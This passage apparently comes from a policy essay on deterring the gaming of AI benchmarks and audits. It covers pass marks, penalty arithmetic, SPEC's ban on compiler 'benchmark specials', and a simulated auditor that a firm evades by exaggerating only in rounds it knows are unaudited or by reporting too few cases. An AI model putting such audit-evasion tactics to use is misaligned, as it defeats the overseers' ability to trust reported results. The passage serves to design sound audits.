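A designer can tell the first two cases apart by calculating the right pass mark at both ends of the cost range. If a point costs between 0.18 and 0.22, developers can add between 9.1 and 11.1 points. A mark of 80.1 then misjudges at most 2% of models, assuming their quality is evenly spread between 50 and 100. For a range from 0.1 to 0.4, the best mark misjudged up to 15% of them. Whether 15% is acceptable depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. An agency that finds it too high should change the test before adjusting the mark further.

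When a designer knows only a range for the cost of gaming, it is safer to choose tools that do little harm if overdone. Too much shared practice mainly wastes computing power, because once practice has made tuning unprofitable, more of it doesn't bring the incentive back. A designer can therefore plan the practice for the lowest plausible cost of gaming. Setting a pass mark that way would be risky, because a mark that is too high rejects good models.

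The third case can arise without warning. One sign is that models' scores rise quickly on the benchmark but barely change on newly written tasks of the same kind. The designer then knows that somebody has found a way to gain points, but not what it is or what it costs, so any higher pass mark would be a guess.

### When a penalty is large enough

A ban deters gaming if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the net gain from gaming. In the agency's example, passing is worth 2. Let c be the total cost of gaming, p the probability that the agency detects it, and L a further penalty on top of losing the pass. A developer whose model would otherwise fail has no reason to game if

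p·(2 + L) > 2 − c

| Probability of detection | Further penalty needed if gaming is free | Further penalty needed if gaming costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 8 |
| 25% | 6 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 |

The middle column doesn't depend on the cost of gaming. If the agency makes the penalty large enough to deter developers who can game at no cost, it will also deter everyone else, including those who use a method the agency has never heard of, as long as that method is equally likely to be caught. The agency still needs a rough idea of what passing is worth. The table also shows that cancelling a dishonest result isn't enough if gaming costs little, because a developer who would have failed anyway loses little by trying.

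Large penalties harm honest developers when audits make mistakes. Suppose the further penalty is 18 and an audit wrongly convicts 1% of honest developers. An honest developer whose model passes then expects to lose 0.2, a tenth of the value of passing. If the agency raised the probability of detection to 50%, it could cut the further penalty to 2, and the expected loss would fall to 0.04. Improving detection is therefore better than increasing penalties. Most benchmark designers have to rely on detection anyway, because they can't fine anybody and can only remove results, publish what they found or exclude the developer from later rounds.

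### SPEC's ban on tuning to one benchmark

SPEC, an industry organisation, has long experience with tests that everybody can see in advance. It publishes processor benchmarks as source code, and manufacturers run them on their own machines and report the speeds. These speeds also depend on the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor. A company that writes a compiler can make it recognise a benchmark program and apply a shortcut that helps with almost nothing else.

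SPEC's (2020) rules for the CPU 2017 benchmarks required that any method of improving performance also work for a class of programs larger than the benchmarks. SPEC admitted that it is sometimes hard to separate legitimate optimisations from those aimed only at the test. It later applied the rule to a compiler that sped up one of the benchmark programs. A notice that SPEC (2023) attached to an existing result said the compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" for a transformation of narrow applicability. The same notice appears on a Lenovo server's result, *Lenovo Global Technology ThinkSystem SR860 V3* (2023). Tom's Hardware and ServeTheHome both traced the notice to Intel's compiler, and Tom's Hardware put the number of marked results at more than 2,600.

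SPEC announced that it would stop publishing results that used the optimisation, but it left the old ones in its database for historical reference. This shows that a benchmark organisation can act against a major company's product. The penalty looks like a weak deterrent, though, because the manufacturers kept whatever sales the marked results had already helped them make. The public notice and the press coverage were probably the more serious part of the penalty.

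In the rules for its CPU 2026 benchmarks, SPEC explicitly bans "benchmark specials" and describes how to identify them:

- A method is a benchmark special if it reacts to SPEC-specific information such as a program's name, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark before compilation.
- A method is not a benchmark special if it speeds up at least part of one independently written real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method and ten without.
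- If a method meets both of these tests or neither, SPEC judges it by further signs, such as whether its preconditions are too specific to occur in ordinary programs.

The second test is the most useful for AI benchmarks because it is based on results outside the benchmark. A designer can apply it to a method that nobody foresaw. An AI developer would have to show that a set of training data also improves performance on independently written tasks. The test is lenient, though. A method that doubled the speed of a benchmark program and sped up one real program by 2% would pass, unless it failed the first test. A designer who wants scores to reflect general ability could instead require the gain elsewhere to be a reasonable share of the gain on the benchmark.

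AI developers would find such a test harder to run. A compiler's author can switch off one optimisation and run the program again, but an AI developer can't remove a set of examples from a finished model and would have to train two copies, one with the examples and one without. That may be affordable for small models or a short final stage of training, but hardly for the whole training of a large model.

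SPEC assumes that testers are honest and relies on disclosure rather than independent auditors, so that others can repeat the test. A report must describe everything that affects performance, and the components must be products that ordinary customers can obtain. SPEC reviews results before publishing them on its website, but companies may publish elsewhere without a review if they follow the rules. If something looks wrong, SPEC can demand a new test. Disclosure works because a rival can buy the same server and compiler. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the training of an AI company's model, so a benchmark that copied SPEC's system would also need some access to training records.

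SPEC's reporting rules are easier to copy. Manufacturers must report a "base" result, with the same compiler settings for every program in a set, and may add a "peak" result with settings chosen for each program. An AI benchmark could likewise require every developer to report one model's scores on all tasks with the same settings, and allow specially tuned scores next to them. Using different models for different benchmarks, as Yann LeCun said Meta did, would then be either visible or a clear breach of the rules.

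### Audits that developers can't plan around

An audit has to be hard to predict. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated firms that report a measurement in each of 12 rounds to an auditor who checks some of them. The setting resembles the monitoring duties in European laws on AI and online platforms. One simulated firm exaggerates by 5 percentage points, but only in rounds without an audit. If the firm knows the schedule, the auditor finds no discrepancy, even if the schedule was drawn at random. If the auditor announces how the draw works but keeps the outcome private, the auditor finds the exaggeration.

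An auditor that checks 4 of the 12 rounds, and always notices an exaggeration in a round it checks, has a one in three chance of catching such a firm if it exaggerates once and an 86% chance if it does so four times. If the schedule is public, the firm can exaggerate in the other eight rounds with no chance of being caught. By the agency's condition for deterrence, if gaming is free, a one in three chance of being caught calls for a further penalty of more than 4, or twice the value of passing. Burnat and Davidson's simulation doesn't test whether firms would be deterred, because it gives them fixed behaviour and no payoffs.

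A firm can also escape by providing too little evidence. The auditor in the simulation raises an alarm if the reported share m differs from the true one by more than

ε + 1.96·√(m(1 − m)/n)

where n is the number of cases behind the report and ε is any tolerance that the rules allow. Take a model that answers about half of the questions correctly, with ε = 0. The limit is 3.1 percentage points for a report based on 1,000 questions and 9.8 for one based on 100. An exaggeration of 5 points would be obvious in the first report and acceptable in the second. Burnat and Davidson therefore test a minimum of 500 cases, at which the limit is 4.4 points.

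Checking more often also produces more false alarms. With a factor of 1.96, each check has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest developer with noisy results, so an auditor who makes four checks would wrongly accuse that developer about 19% of the time. To bring this down to 5% across all four, the auditor has to raise the factor to 2.5. The limit at 500 questions then rises to 5.6 points, and the auditor again misses the 5-point exaggeration. To catch it, the auditor would need reports based on at least 625 questions.

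Another simulated auditor starts with two scheduled checks and, if it finds a suspicious gap, checks every later round. This works against a firm that exaggerates all the time, but not against one that knows the two dates and behaves well on them, because the auditor never finds a gap. Leaderboard operators should therefore announce the rules, the penalties and the share of results they will check, but keep their choice of results secret until developers have submitted them. For each chosen result, they could run the same version of the model on new questions and ask for the training records behind the score.
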